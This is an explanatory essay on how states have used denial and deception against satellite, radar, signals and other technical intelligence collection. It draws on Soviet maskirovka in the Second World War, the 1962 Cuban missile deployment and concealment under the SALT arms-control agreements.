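# Denial and deception against technical intelligence collection

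## What technical collection sees and how it can be defeated

States and other groups with something to hide use denial and deception to keep opponents from finding out what they are doing. Armies practised both long before modern sensors existed. In the twentieth century, governments began to watch one another with aircraft, satellites, radio intercept stations and seismometers. Gathering intelligence with such sensors, rather than through human informants, is called technical collection. Governments have used it to count missiles, check compliance with arms treaties and search for secret weapons programmes. The governments being watched have responded by burying, disguising, encrypting and carefully timing their work. How well either side does depends a good deal on how quickly the watched side learns which signs give it away. The same question now applies to the data centers and chips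 that companies use for artificial intelligence, because any agreement to limit them would need some way of checking compliance.

### What the sensors pick up

Intelligence services traditionally divide their sources into disciplines, or "INTs". Clark (2013), in *Perspectives on Intelligence Collection*, remarks that how people view these disciplines depends on their position. For the party being watched, the natural division is by the physical trace, or signature, that each sensor needs, such as heat, earth dug up, or a radio signal.

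Optical cameras record reflected sunlight. Their pictures are the easiest to read because they resemble what the eye would see from above, but the cameras need daylight and a clear sky, and they record only the outside of things. The detail they capture depends on resolution, roughly the width of ground that one dot of the image covers. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021) gives a resolution of 80 metres for Landsat-1, the American civilian satellite of 1972, at which a football pitch fills about one dot. Commercial satellites reached one metre in 1999 and about 30 centimetres by 2021, at which a car covers about fifteen dots by six. Millington's *The Impact of ISTAR on Military Deception*, a Royal Air Force officer's essay from the early 2000s, puts the threshold for real intelligence value at one metre, though three metres will show that military equipment is present.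 ISTAR stands for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance.

Infrared sensors detect light beyond the visible range. At longer, thermal wavelengths, they record the heat that objects give off, so a thermal image can show at night whether a plant is running. Clouds still block the view, and thermal images are usually less detailed than ordinary photographs. Related instruments split light into hundreds of narrow bands, so analysts can identify surface materials by their spectra. Göttsche and Glaser note that some of the orbiting instruments resolve only 20 to 30 metres and revisit a site infrequently.

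Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, using the movement of the aircraft or satellite to imitate a much larger antenna. Because it supplies its own illumination, it works in the dark, and its pulses pass through most cloud. It measures how strongly and from where a surface reflects, rather than what the object looks like. A piece of metal with several inward corners reflects the pulse straight back, so its echo is far stronger than its size would suggest. Millington points out that such a reflector can pass for a tank on a radar image.

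Another weakness of all satellite imaging is that orbits are regular, so anyone who has tracked a satellite for a while can predict when it will next pass over. The revisit time is the interval between two observations of the same place. During the 1991 Gulf War, according to Millington, American-led forces needed three days to image all their targets, and an image could take another 18 hours to reach an analyst. By 2021, large constellations of small satellites had cut the revisit time for the whole planet to a day. A concealment window is any period in which an actor can carry out an activity unobserved. Gaps between passes create such windows, and both sides can calculate their length from the orbits. Cloud and darkness create others for some sensors.

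Intercept stations and satellites collect radio emissions. Communications intercept covers a far larger area than imaging, and it may come closer to revealing what people intend, since people discuss their plans. But it works only if they do so over a channel that someone else can hear and understand. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a history by a former CIA officer who worked on the problem for about half his career, lists the usual countermeasures as encryption, landlines and couriers. Telemetry intercept has a narrower use. A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its engines and acceleration to its engineers, and a foreign station that receives the same signal can estimate the missile's performance. The engineers can encrypt the signal, and there is nothing to intercept between tests.

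Other instruments measure the ground, air and water. Seismometers record the waves from an underground nuclear explosion, which differ from those of an earthquake because an explosion pushes outward in every direction while an earthquake slips along a fault. A small enough blast cannot be picked out from natural tremors and mining explosions. Seismometers also give no warning before a test, which limits their use to anyone hoping to prevent one. Air sampling can pick up gases and particles that leak from nuclear plants. Göttsche and Glaser report that an extensive feasibility study ranked plutonium separation among the easiest activities to detect by air sampling and uranium enrichment by gas centrifuge as the hardest. A sampling network would be expensive, and its operators would need to know how much of each gas declared plants release in ordinary operation. The plants' owners have been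 reluctant to share that information.

### Hiding the truth and planting a falsehood

Denial prevents a watcher from collecting true information, while deception gives the watcher false information to lead it to a wrong conclusion. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) makes a similar distinction, and Bruce adds that a deceiver can also use carefully selected true information.

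A chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya shows how deception differs from denial. In 1990 the Libyans wanted foreign governments to believe that fire had put the plant out of action. They painted scorch marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances to the scene. In earlier reports, American intelligence had accepted the fire as real. An analyst who had just taken a CIA course on deception then compared the evidence with several rival explanations, a technique known as analysis of competing hypotheses, and concluded that the building was intact and still producing. If the Libyans had only roofed over the site, that would have been denial, and the analysts would at least have known that there was something they could not see. The staged fire instead gave them a false explanation and a reason to stop looking.

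In practice, deception needs denial. The painted walls at Rabta could mislead analysts viewing images taken from a distance but hardly a visitor standing beside them, so the deception worked only while outsiders could not get a close look. Godson and Wirtz argue that cover stories in general require the deceiver to keep accurate information from the target while supplying the false story.

### From an activity to a judgement about it

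Sensors can rarely record what a government most wants to know. A camera cannot photograph a decision to go to war, or the purpose of a machine under a roof. Analysts therefore work from indicators, which are signatures or other observable signs that they treat as proxies for an activity they cannot see directly. For example, if a state is tunnelling into a mountain to house a secret plant, the activity is the digging, and its signature is a growing heap of spoil at the tunnel mouth. From experience of other sites, analysts take a heap that grows at a certain rate as an indicator of a large underground hall. They combine this with other evidence, perhaps a new power line, and judge that the state is building such a plant. The watched state can interfere at any step between the activity and the judgement.

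The most direct way to defeat collection is to remove the signature. The diggers cart the spoil away at night, an army camouflages its vehicles or moves them only between satellite passes, and a ministry replaces radio messages with couriers. These measures all have drawbacks. Couriers are slow, and a construction crew that stops work whenever a satellite is due takes longer to finish.

An actor can instead leave the real signature alone and imitate it elsewhere. Metal reflectors scattered among tanks on a plain produce similar radar echoes, so the watcher has to spend time or bombs finding out which echoes come from tanks.

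Analysts also have limited attention. Millington thought data saturation was an especially serious problem for intercept, where there is so much traffic that analysts have to be selective. Millington also warned that a deceiver will target whichever sensor analysts trust most. Software has since taken over some of the sorting. Göttsche and Glaser describe programs that compare successive images of a nuclear site and flag changes for a person to examine. This helps with volume, but someone still has to decide which changes the software should flag, and an actor who learns the rule can avoid triggering flags or trigger them constantly.

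Deception can also exploit analysts' judgement. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, applied experimental psychology to intelligence work and concluded that people are far easier to deceive when the deceiver reinforces what they already believe, because they fit new facts into the picture they have. His most extreme example comes from the Second World War, when British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it had secretly turned, in order to make its other double agents look more credible. The agent's German handlers went on trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

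Israel's surprise in October 1973 is the standard case of sensors detecting preparations for an attack and analysts misreading them. Egypt had repeatedly called up reservists and moved troops to the Suez Canal. The Israelis had often mobilised in response, only for nothing to happen, and they came to treat the movements as routine. They knew of the final build-up from photographs, electronic surveillance and human sources. The CIA had obtained the Egyptian plan of attack that May but had not taken it seriously. "Nobody made any mistakes about the facts," said Henry Kissinger, then American secretary of state. Heuer partly explains the failure, citing a classified American post-mortem which found that analysts had compared each day's report with the previous day's, where the changes were small enough to explain away, and had never reviewed the accumulated evidence as a whole.

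Heuer concluded that better collection is often not enough. His evidence came largely from laboratory experiments, and he conceded that it is hard to show that a particular bias caused a particular historical failure. Still, a shortage of sensors does not easily explain the 1973 case.

### Why a known indicator loses value

An indicator works because an activity and its signature normally occur together. Once the watched actor knows that someone is relying on the signature, it has a reason to hide it while continuing the activity, or to fake it without the activity. A watcher that does not notice is worse off than if it had never had the indicator. For example, if tunnel spoil starts leaving in covered trucks, analysts who no longer see it at the entrance may wrongly conclude that digging has stopped.

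Godson and Wirtz write that the targets of technical collection can learn about it from published secrets and leaks, espionage, diplomatic protests, and experience fighting American forces. Protests give information away because a government has to show some of what it knows to accuse another convincingly. According to Bruce, a classified American estimate completed in 1998 examined denial and deception by ten states and identified growing foreign knowledge of American collection as a source of the countermeasures that were defeating it.

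The adaptation lag is the time between a watched actor learning of an indicator and putting an effective countermeasure in place. It may be short if the actor only has to stop using a telephone, and very long if it has to rebuild a factory inside a mountain. The actor also has to find out whether the countermeasure works. Godson and Wirtz count feedback among the requirements of a successful campaign, meaning that the deceiver needs some way to learn how the target has interpreted what it was shown. A state with a spy in the opposing service can adjust quickly, but a state without one may spend years hiding the wrong thing.

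Indicators also differ in how hard they are to fake. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished easily faked signals of an actor's intentions from what he called indices, which are too difficult to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a review of his work, credits him with examining how actors manipulate indices too, so the difference is one of degree. A missile unit can keep radio silence with some inconvenience. Hiding all trace of the heat from a large industrial plant is much harder, since the plant has to release it somewhere.

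### Two views of who has the advantage

On one view, the hider is bound to win because it chooses the time and place, while the watcher must have the right sensor pointed at the right spot at that moment. Millington argued that only small parts of a battlefield are transparent at any instant, because sensors are few and each has many limits. The figures that seem to support this view are weaker than they look. Bruce cites a study of 161 deceptions between 1914 and 1972 in which more than 90 percent succeeded. But Heuer observed that successful deceptions stick in the memory and attract historians, and failed ones are easily lost. The study also covers a period that had imaging satellites only in its last dozen years. In Bruce's own review of eight major intelligence failures, denial had contributed to all eight and deception to six, but because he began with failures, the review cannot show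 how often denial was tried and failed.

The rival view is that many independent sensors make a large activity impossible to hide for long. Göttsche and Glaser argue on technical grounds that a network relying on more than one signature is more robust. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor has a 30 percent chance of catching some activity in a given month. One sensor will miss it 70 percent of the time. Five independent sensors will all miss it only 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), and over three months the chance that none of them detects it falls below half a percent.

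That calculation assumes the observations are independent, but cloud blocks optical and thermal sensors at the same time. A roof that defeats a camera in January will probably defeat it in March, so the later months add less than the calculation suggests. An analyst's mistaken belief can also lead them to discount the evidence from every sensor at once, as happened in 1973.

Two Soviet command bunkers outside Moscow, near Chekhov and Sharapovo, show that a very good disguise can last a decade and that patient observation can still defeat it. They belonged to a building programme that had begun in the late 1940s, and from above they resembled research facilities. A US Air Force group discovered their purpose in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of imagery and looking for anomalies. Whether that counts as hiding something "for long" depends on what the hider needs. An army preparing a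 surprise attack needs to keep the other side ignorant for days or weeks. A secret weapons programme needs years of secrecy, and over that time even a modest yearly chance of discovery may deter a government with enough to lose.

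## Soviet maskirovka from the Second World War to the Cuban missile crisis

Soviet officers used the word maskirovka for work like disguising the bunkers near Chekhov and Sharapovo. *A Little Masquerade* (Maier, 2016) takes its title from the literal translation, but the Soviet army used the word for much more than disguise. According to *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (Pirnie, 1985), the Red Army's 1939 regulations used the term to cover concealment, simulation, misinformation and feints. Simulation meant imitating forces that did not exist, for instance with dummy tanks or false radio traffic. Maskirovka therefore covers both denial and deception, and Soviet staffs planned them together.

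### The doctrine and how the army learned it

Soviet writers divided maskirovka into three levels. At the tactical level, units up to about the size of a division hid themselves. *Maskirovka* (Beaumont, 1982) lists nets, paint, smoke, vegetation, darkness and dummy equipment among their methods, and by the early 1980s they also had radar reflectors. At the operational level, an army or a "front" (a group of several armies) kept radio silence, moved its forces in secret and built false troop concentrations. At the strategic level, the high command concealed the preparation of whole campaigns. *Soviet Operational Deception* (Armstrong, 1988) stresses that deception by armies and fronts worked only if the units below them kept strict discipline. Cooking fires lit in the open could reveal the real army even if the false one was convincing.

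Commanders had to settle their maskirovka in their first decision about an operation, so the staff wrote it into the plan from the start. Maier notes that American doctrine also differs in directing deception only at enemy forces, while Russian doctrine lets a commander deceive friendly troops and civilians too if the benefits seem worth the risk. The planners of the 1962 deployment to Cuba made heavy use of this option.

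Most of the army could do much less than the regulations required. General Georgi Zhukov did surprise the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol, on the Manchurian border, in August 1939, with night movements and false messages by radio and telephone. But when Germany invaded in 1941, most Soviet units could manage little beyond basic camouflage. In Moscow, crews altered building facades and the apparent layout of streets to hide bomb damage. Beaumont reports that the Germans saw through this because the river and the basic plan of the city could not be changed. The army's first full maskirovka operation, in July 1942, used false coded messages and more than 800 mock-ups, but the offensive it supported made only slow progress. By that November, before the encirclement of the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad, Soviet engineers had built 22 bridges over the Don, five of them fakes to draw German fire.

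### Operation Bagration, 1944

In the summer of 1944, the Soviet General Staff planned to destroy Army Group Centre, the German force holding Belorussia, in an offensive codenamed Bagration. It wanted the Germans to expect the main attack elsewhere. By then, German intelligence relied mainly on radio intercept, aerial photographs and agents in territory the Germans had lost, and the Soviet plan included measures against all three.

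On 3 May the General Staff ordered two fronts to simulate large forces, one near Pskov in the north and the other near the Moldavian border in the south. Rodion Malinovsky, who was Soviet defence minister during the Cuban crisis, commanded the southern one. His orders, quoted in The Daily Telegraph (2024), were to simulate eight to nine rifle divisions with tanks and artillery. Real men and vehicles had to move around the area, with real anti-aircraft guns beside the mock-ups. Soviet fighters patrolled overhead, but not so aggressively that they stopped German aircraft from taking photographs. The front also had to photograph its own dummies from the air. This gave Malinovsky's staff part of the feedback that Godson and Wirtz think a deceiver needs, because they could see what a German camera would record but not how German analysts would interpret it.

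Meanwhile the real forces moved towards Belorussia. A directive of 29 May allowed them to march only at night, except for small groups, which could move by day when the weather was too bad for flying. Newly arrived units kept radio silence, and anti-aircraft batteries were not allowed to fire together at a lone reconnaissance aircraft, because the volume of fire would have shown how many guns there were. When the 5th Guards Tank Army left Ukraine, its staff left behind a script of radio messages for others to transmit, including some in deliberately weak code. The front it had left built five false concentration areas for tanks and twelve for artillery, made tread marks and broadcast engine noise. Pirnie judges these displays only partly effective, apparently because German agents reported that the tanks were mock-ups.

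The attack began in stages between 22 and 24 June. Pirnie puts German losses at about 25 divisions and 350,000 men, while the Hoover Institution counts 28 divisions destroyed out of 34. The German command expected the main blow in the south until 20 June. A month earlier, Hitler had moved a panzer corps, Army Group Centre's only mobile reserve, to the neighbouring army group in the south.

The dummies do not explain that transfer, because the corps left on 20 May and the General Staff had scheduled the simulations for 5 to 15 June. Foreign Armies East, the German army's intelligence branch for the Soviet front, was already predicting relative quiet in Belorussia in early May. The displays therefore probably strengthened a belief the Germans already held, which Heuer describes as the easy kind of deception. German weaknesses also helped. The National Interest's *Operation Bagration* mentions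 the shrinking German air force, which could fly fewer reconnaissance missions, and headquarters that often ignored warnings from below. German suspicion of Soviet deception helped the Soviets too, because three German armies in the sector detected preparations for an attack, but on 2 June Foreign Armies East dismissed the activity as an apparent deception.

Pirnie concludes that wartime maskirovka "was not sophisticated, but it was clever and effective". That seems fair, since most of it consisted of moving at night and staying off the radio, and the army had to stay hidden for only a few weeks.

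### Shipping missiles to Cuba

In the spring of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to place nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 145 kilometres from the United States. The General Staff had to move them across an ocean that American forces watched closely, to an island that American aircraft regularly photographed. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002), a study in the CIA's journal by a former American intelligence officer, describes the concealment from the first meetings to the launch sites.

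The General Staff began planning with only four generals and a colonel. They used no typists. A colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal, and the full plan was still handwritten when Malinovsky and Khrushchev approved it in early July. From May to October, officers carried every message about the operation by hand rather than trust even coded radio, so there were no transmissions to intercept and decrypt.

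The planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of the Soviet Union, to suggest an Arctic exercise. They issued many units with skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas, and told the troops only that they were going somewhere cold. They told missile engineers, who needed a more precise story, that they were taking intercontinental missiles to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island. One general was still puzzled by his winter clothing when he reached Cuba. Anatoli Gribkov, a senior General Staff officer who helped plan the operation, told him that tropical kit might have revealed the destination.

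Trains carried the men and equipment at night to eight ports, four in the north and four on the Black Sea, so that no single port would reveal the scale of the movement. Dockers stowed weapons below where they could. They boarded up some of the equipment on deck to look like part of the ship, and shielded crated missiles and launchers with metal sheets to defeat infrared photography. Tractors, harvesters and ordinary trucks stood in plain view on the top deck. Captains learned their destination only at a set point in the Atlantic, when they opened a sealed envelope with a KGB officer present. The soldiers spent most of the 18- to 20-day voyage below closed hatches, where the temperature reached 49°C, and came up for air in small groups at night.

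Hansen writes that the first SS-4 medium-range missiles arrived at the port of Mariel aboard the freighter Omsk on 8 September. Igor Statsenko, the commander of the missile division, wrote in a top-secret post-mortem that December that the Omsk arrived at Casilda, on the south coast, on 9 September (Statsenko, 1962, *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division*). The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Ministry Releases Cuban Missile Crisis Records* (2017) also gives 9 September.

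In Cuba, the missiles travelled only between about midnight and five in the morning. Statsenko describes columns of heavy Cuban vehicles setting out on decoy routes an hour or more before the real convoys, and staged road accidents with people posing as injured. The Soviet escorts wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders in memorised Spanish. By late October there were about 41,900 Soviet personnel on the island, four times the American estimate.

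That error is the best evidence that the Soviets concealed the cargo and the number of men, but they did not hide the shipping itself. Defense Media Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis Anniversary* reports that Western forces photographed every ship in the fleet several times on each trip. By late August, the National Security Agency, which handles American intercepts, had counted 57 voyages in little more than a month and had noticed ships falsely declaring their ports and cargo. Some American experts suspected that one freighter, the Poltava, had missiles in its hold, because it belonged to a class with large hatches that the Soviets tended to use to carry missiles. They could see trucks on its decks but could not see into the hold.

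### True reports from people nobody believed

The covered missiles were too long to turn corners in Cuban villages, and their carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes, so people noticed and talked. According to Hansen, the Soviets and Cubans responded by spreading accurate information about the deployment through Cuban exile groups and their newspapers, especially in Miami. The CIA distrusted these groups and discounted what they said. Cuban intelligence had also intercepted some 17,000 letters from Cubans to friends and relatives abroad that mentioned the troops or missiles. In late September it released them all, expecting the CIA to ignore them, which it did.

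This is a clever trick because it uses the watcher's distrust of its sources to hide the truth. The evidence that anyone planned it is thin, though. It comes from one former Cuban intelligence officer, and Hansen cautions that no other Cuban officer had published an account. Refugees had been reporting weapons hidden in caves for some time, and other reports described African troops with rings in their noses. The CIA might have dismissed the true reports because it was receiving so many implausible ones, even if Cuba had done nothing to discredit them.

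Keeley (2022) credits accumulating reports from human sources with prompting the flight that found the missiles in Cuba. In one, written on 7 September in secret ink or something similar, a low-ranking Cuban agent described "very secret and important work" near San Cristóbal, west of Havana. This report matched two refugee accounts of large missiles heading west. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, gives the reports a smaller role. In his account, they put San Cristóbal at the top of the target list, but nobody at the decisive meeting insisted on a flight to check that site.

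### The argument over the palm trees

Soviet officials had disagreed from the beginning about whether the missiles could stay hidden once they arrived. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the missile forces, travelled to Cuba in May posing as an agricultural expert. Radchenko and Zubok's *Blundering on the brink* describes him as an artilleryman who knew little about missiles. He came back assuring Khrushchev that palm trees would cover them, and Sharaf Rashidov, the politician leading the delegation, agreed. Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy prime minister, considered Biryuzov a fool and warned Khrushchev that the Americans would easily spot the launchers and might bomb them. According to HistoryNet, Khrushchev eventually told Mikoyan to drop the subject. Gribkov thought only someone with no military experience could expect palms to hide a missile site.

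Statsenko found about 50 trees to the hectare, with crowns three or four metres across. Even at four metres, the crowns would shade only about 630 square metres of each hectare, or one-sixteenth of the ground. He and his fellow officers had raised the lack of cover with their superiors after flying over the island in July, but Radchenko and Zubok find that the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. Secrecy probably made the problem worse, because the five officers working by hand in Moscow could hardly consult many people who knew Cuban soil and weather. The surveyors learned only on the island that its power supply ran at the wrong frequency for Soviet equipment.

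The missile sites were hard to hide for reasons besides the palms. An SS-4 launcher stood on a large concrete slab, surrounded by fuel trucks, buildings and hundreds of metres of thick cable, which limited how far crews could spread out the vehicles. Castro's government crowded the equipment further by capping each area at 400 to 500 hectares so that few families would have to move. Heavy rain and humid ground ruled out underground shelters, so the men lived in rows of tents, which Statsenko called one of the main signs that gave them away. His camouflage nets were coloured for northern vegetation and stood out against the tropical green. He had twice proposed hillier areas with thicker cover. His superiors rejected the first set because it fell outside the General Staff's directive, and the second because it was under an international air route.

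### The gap in the photographs and the flight of 14 October

The sites stayed secret for a month chiefly because American aircraft stopped flying over them. Until September, the CIA's high-altitude U-2s had crossed Cuba about twice a month. On 29 August one photographed an anti-aircraft missile site of the type that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Another U-2 was lost over China on 9 September. The next day, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, fearing an international uproar if a third went down, persuaded a White House meeting to replace the remaining long September flight with four short ones, two offshore and two passing briefly over central and eastern Cuba. The CIA also cancelled flights when forecasters expected more than 25 percent cloud, which delayed the schedule into October because it was hurricane season.

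Recognisable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area on 17 or 18 September, so a flight soon afterwards could have found it. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that the Soviets would bring in offensive missiles, and thought the anti-aircraft sites were meant to stop the Americans from seeing the missiles. Holland writes that he was wrong about the purpose, because the Soviets planned to use the sites to protect the missiles from air attack. Even so, the sites kept the missiles concealed for a time. McCone returned from his honeymoon in late September and pressed for better coverage, and on 9 October President Kennedy approved a single short pass over western Cuba. Bad weather and pilot training delayed it by five days.

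According to Kent (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, Major Richard Heyser began crossing Cuba at 7:37 on the morning of 14 October, flying almost due north. In six minutes he took 928 photographs of an area the United States had not photographed for 45 days. Analysts identified medium-range missiles the following afternoon. They could compare the sites with known launch sites in the Soviet Union, which The New York Review of Books notes were identical. In Hansen's account, the Soviet crews stretched tarpaulins and nets over the missiles and smeared them with mud or paint only after Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October.

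Soviet planners must have known the threat from aerial reconnaissance. Their government had known about the U-2 for years, and the same operation had fitted metal sheets on its ships to guard against infrared cameras. But launch sites were harder to hide than crates, which needed only a cover and travelled on ships that left after a few days. A site stayed in place as it grew, and hiding it would have meant disguising the roads, the concrete and the camp as well as the missiles. The deadlines for readiness left little time for that.

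### How far to trust the participants

More than thirty of the 76 notes in Hansen's study cite a book that Gribkov co-wrote in the 1990s. Gribkov had helped to plan the operation, so he had good reason to exaggerate its success. American records nevertheless support his claim that American intelligence missed the meaning of the shipping surge until nearly all the men were ashore. An intelligence estimate of 19 September judged that the Soviets were unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the president's advisory board later called the deployment a "near-total intelligence surprise". The board's ten-page report did not mention deception.

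Statsenko had different motives, because he wrote within weeks of the events for superiors who might punish him. He was frank about many lapses. His own survey party flew out as civil aviation specialists, a story that Pravda printed, but learned on arrival that their cover had been changed to agricultural specialists. They then waited three hours at Havana airport before being housed in well-known military buildings. However, he insisted that the Americans had obtained only indirect confirmation of missile troops, and only from low-level flights after 22 October, although American analysts had identified the missiles a week before that date. He reported that all 24 launchers were ready to fire by 27 October. According to Gribkov's book, only about half the missiles were ready even for fuelling in late October, and none was programmed for flight.

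The wartime record has a similar problem, since German generals who praised Soviet cunning were also explaining their own defeats. Maps drawn at the time are safer evidence. Armstrong found that German intelligence maps for 30 October 1943 still placed a Soviet tank army in a bridgehead south of Kiev that it had left two days earlier. The army had moved north of the city, leaving dummy tanks and working radios in the bridgehead. German maps showed its movements about four days late, which was long enough for its attack to come as a complete surprise.

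Anadyr had to delay discovery for much longer. Hansen believes that analysts trained to recognise deception could have uncovered the operation well before Heyser's flight. Holland puts more weight on the missing photographs, and the evidence better supports his view, because the analysts had no recent pictures of western Cuba. He also thinks the missiles were found only just in time. Statsenko's first regiment reported itself ready on 20 October, six days after the flight. If cloud over Cuba or caution in Washington had delayed the flight by another week or so, Kennedy would have faced missiles that his advisers believed could already be fired.

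## Satellites, arms treaties and concealment, 1960 to 1991

The Americans stopped flying U-2s over the Soviet Union after losing one there in May 1960, though they were still flying them over Cuba in 1962. Photographic satellites took over the Soviet flights' work in August 1960. According to *Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), a top-secret Rand Corporation study for the American arms control agency, released in 2025, the early satellites could at best make out objects about eight metres across, which was enough to find a missile base.

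### The end of the missile gap

Khrushchev had boasted for years that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles. American analysts could not verify this, and many in Washington feared a "missile gap". The official estimate in force at the start of 1960 projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In mid-1961, the agencies' figures ranged from "a few" to 125 launchers, according to a paper published by the State Department, which already described the official range of 50 to 100 as probably too high. In September 1961 a new estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut the number to between 10 and 25.

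Perry writes that two successful satellite missions in 1960 were enough to prove the Soviet boasts hollow. This slightly overstates how quickly the photographs settled the question, since the agencies were still arguing a year after the first film came back, but the photographs did discredit the boasts before long.

The cameras improved quickly, and by 1970 they routinely picked out objects 45 centimetres across. According to Perry, satellite images in 1977 could show whether a car had a number plate, but the number was not quite legible.

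### Knowing when the satellite is due

*Problems of Camouflaging the Air Defense Forces of the Country* (Sozinov, 1974) explains how Soviet air defence units were supposed to respond to satellite passes. Sozinov, a general, wrote the article for a secret military journal in 1966, and the CIA circulated its translation in 1974. Soviet trackers could forecast each pass several days ahead. Regional headquarters were to have the forecast up to three days in advance, large units two days and smaller units at least one. The forecast was to include the time, the altitude and the coordinates of the satellite's track. Duty officers then plotted the pass on boards and globes.

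As the satellite passed overhead, crews were to cover their equipment and limit the movement of people and vehicles. Radar operators who were not on a combat task were to switch off their sets, and nobody was to transmit with new radar models. At the dummy positions, soldiers moved about and turned on obsolete radars so that American intercept satellites would record the signals.

Sozinov was frank about what did not work. Roads revealed every large air defence site, and crews could hide only short stretches of them. Factories painted equipment in a single colour, and repainting it in the field twice a year was expensive. Inflatable mock-ups were also expensive, and someone on the ground might notice them in peacetime, so he wanted to keep them in reserve until war threatened. He also thought the Americans were taking pictures with their Samos satellites, but Perry records that they had abandoned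 all the photographic versions by 1965. The mistake hardly mattered, because crews needed to know when a satellite would pass overhead, not which series it belonged to.

Within a few years the Soviets were running a similar system nationwide. Harris, in *Breakout*, a 1976 draft for the same agency, calls it OMEGA and dates its activation to 1969–1971. The Soviets used it to control radio and radar emissions across the country and to tell units when to hide from observation. By 1974, crews in different places had begun hiding the transport of strategic missiles and signs of submarine construction at about the same time, which Harris took as evidence of central planning.

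In the 1970s the Americans flew two main kinds of photographic satellite. HEXAGON covered wide areas, while GAMBIT took sharper pictures of small ones. Soviet trackers told them apart by their usual orbits, and the Americans twice swapped the orbits to mislead them. The first swap, according to Perry, apparently confused the trackers, and GAMBIT photographed equipment that Soviet crews had previously concealed. From 1975 the trackers could readily tell the two satellites apart. Crews would then leave some items in the open for HEXAGON and cover or remove them when GAMBIT was overhead.

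### How much of this is documented

The evidence in these papers varies in strength. Sozinov's article shows what a senior officer wanted, but it is partly a plea for better equipment, so it cannot show how many units did as he asked. American analysts saw the behaviour around GAMBIT in their own photographs, but the trackers' confusion is inferred. OMEGA is more of a reconstruction, based partly on intercepted communications.

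The Americans were also guessing at how the Soviets had learned so much. Perry suggests that Washington had become careless with satellite photographs, that American negotiators gave away details in arms talks, and that the Soviets learned by viewing their own installations from their own satellites. Stolen satellite manuals became a source later. Harris reports that when the first HEXAGON went up, Soviet operators immediately entered its basic mission and coverage width into their warning system, as if they already knew them.

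Harris admits that the Americans had barely looked for deception. The National Security Agency began its first sustained study in 1971. The national photo-interpretation centre assigned one person to the subject in 1973, and by late 1976 both specialists had moved to other work. He therefore treats the known Soviet concealment as a minimum, because analysts cannot count the tricks that fooled them. Perry mentions a suspicion that the Soviets were sometimes clumsy on purpose, to draw attention from better concealment elsewhere, but he found no way to prove or disprove it.

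### The bargain of 1972

For years American governments had wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but Soviet governments had called that espionage. In November 1961 Soviet negotiators proposed instead that each side check a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests with its "existing national technical means", a phrase that came to cover satellites, large radars and other remote sensors. In missile negotiations in 1970, the Soviets rejected every meaningful proposal for on-site inspection but accepted an American proposal that neither side interfere with the other's technical means.

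In May 1972 the two governments signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which capped launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences. Both contain nearly the same clauses on verification. In Article V of the Interim Agreement, as reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), each side promises "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party" and "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means".

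This was a real concession from a state whose army wrote maskirovka into every plan, but it covered only concealment that interfered with checking these agreements. A government could still hide whatever the agreements did not limit, such as the accuracy of its warheads. Under Article V, the duty also "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. Harris argues that this exemption also covered OMEGA, since it was running by May 1972.

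Another weakness was a phrase the Soviets had added, which required each side to use its sensors in keeping with "generally recognized principles of international law". A Soviet writer had argued in 1960 that spying from orbit was unlawful, and Harris feared that Moscow might one day declare that the highest-resolution American satellites were being used for espionage. Perry thought this unlikely but noted that missiles in Cuba had also seemed unlikely.

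The negotiators had mostly limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos, which are large and do not move. The Americans refused to include limits on missiles with several warheads because no satellite could check them. Harris complained that the law therefore protected the signs that were easiest to see and often less important. Complaints went to a Standing Consultative Commission, which dealt with compliance and ambiguous situations, according to NTI, an American arms control organisation. The commission was a forum for the two governments and had no outside judge.

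According to Perry, concealment became more widespread after 1972 and could increase further without violating the letter of the agreement. He took the increase as evidence that the Soviets had come to understand how good the American cameras were.

### What an encrypted missile test hides

The next agreement, SALT II, signed in June 1979, included limits that a camera could not measure. It restricted how many warheads each type of missile could carry and allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. To stop a government from passing off a new missile as an old one, the treaty also limited how much a missile could change. Its throw-weight, the total load it can deliver, could change by no more than 5 percent, but throw-weight, unlike length, cannot be measured from a photograph.

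Analysts can estimate how many warheads a missile was built to carry by counting the jumps in acceleration that its telemetry records. Acceleration equals thrust divided by mass, so if acceleration jumps while thrust stays the same, the missile has become lighter. Suppose the final stage and its warheads have a mass of 2,000 kilograms, and the telemetry shows their acceleration rising from 0.50 to 0.55 metres per second squared. The mass must have fallen to 2,000 × 0.50/0.55, or about 1,820 kilograms, so the stage has released something of about 180 kilograms. With data on thrust and fuel from the earlier stages, analysts can also estimate throw-weight.

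SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where this impeded verification of the treaty, and the two governments then disagreed over what "impeded" meant. The Americans complained that Soviet encryption was hiding data they needed. When the Soviets asked which data, the Americans would not say, because answering would have revealed to Soviet engineers which signals American stations could pick up and use.

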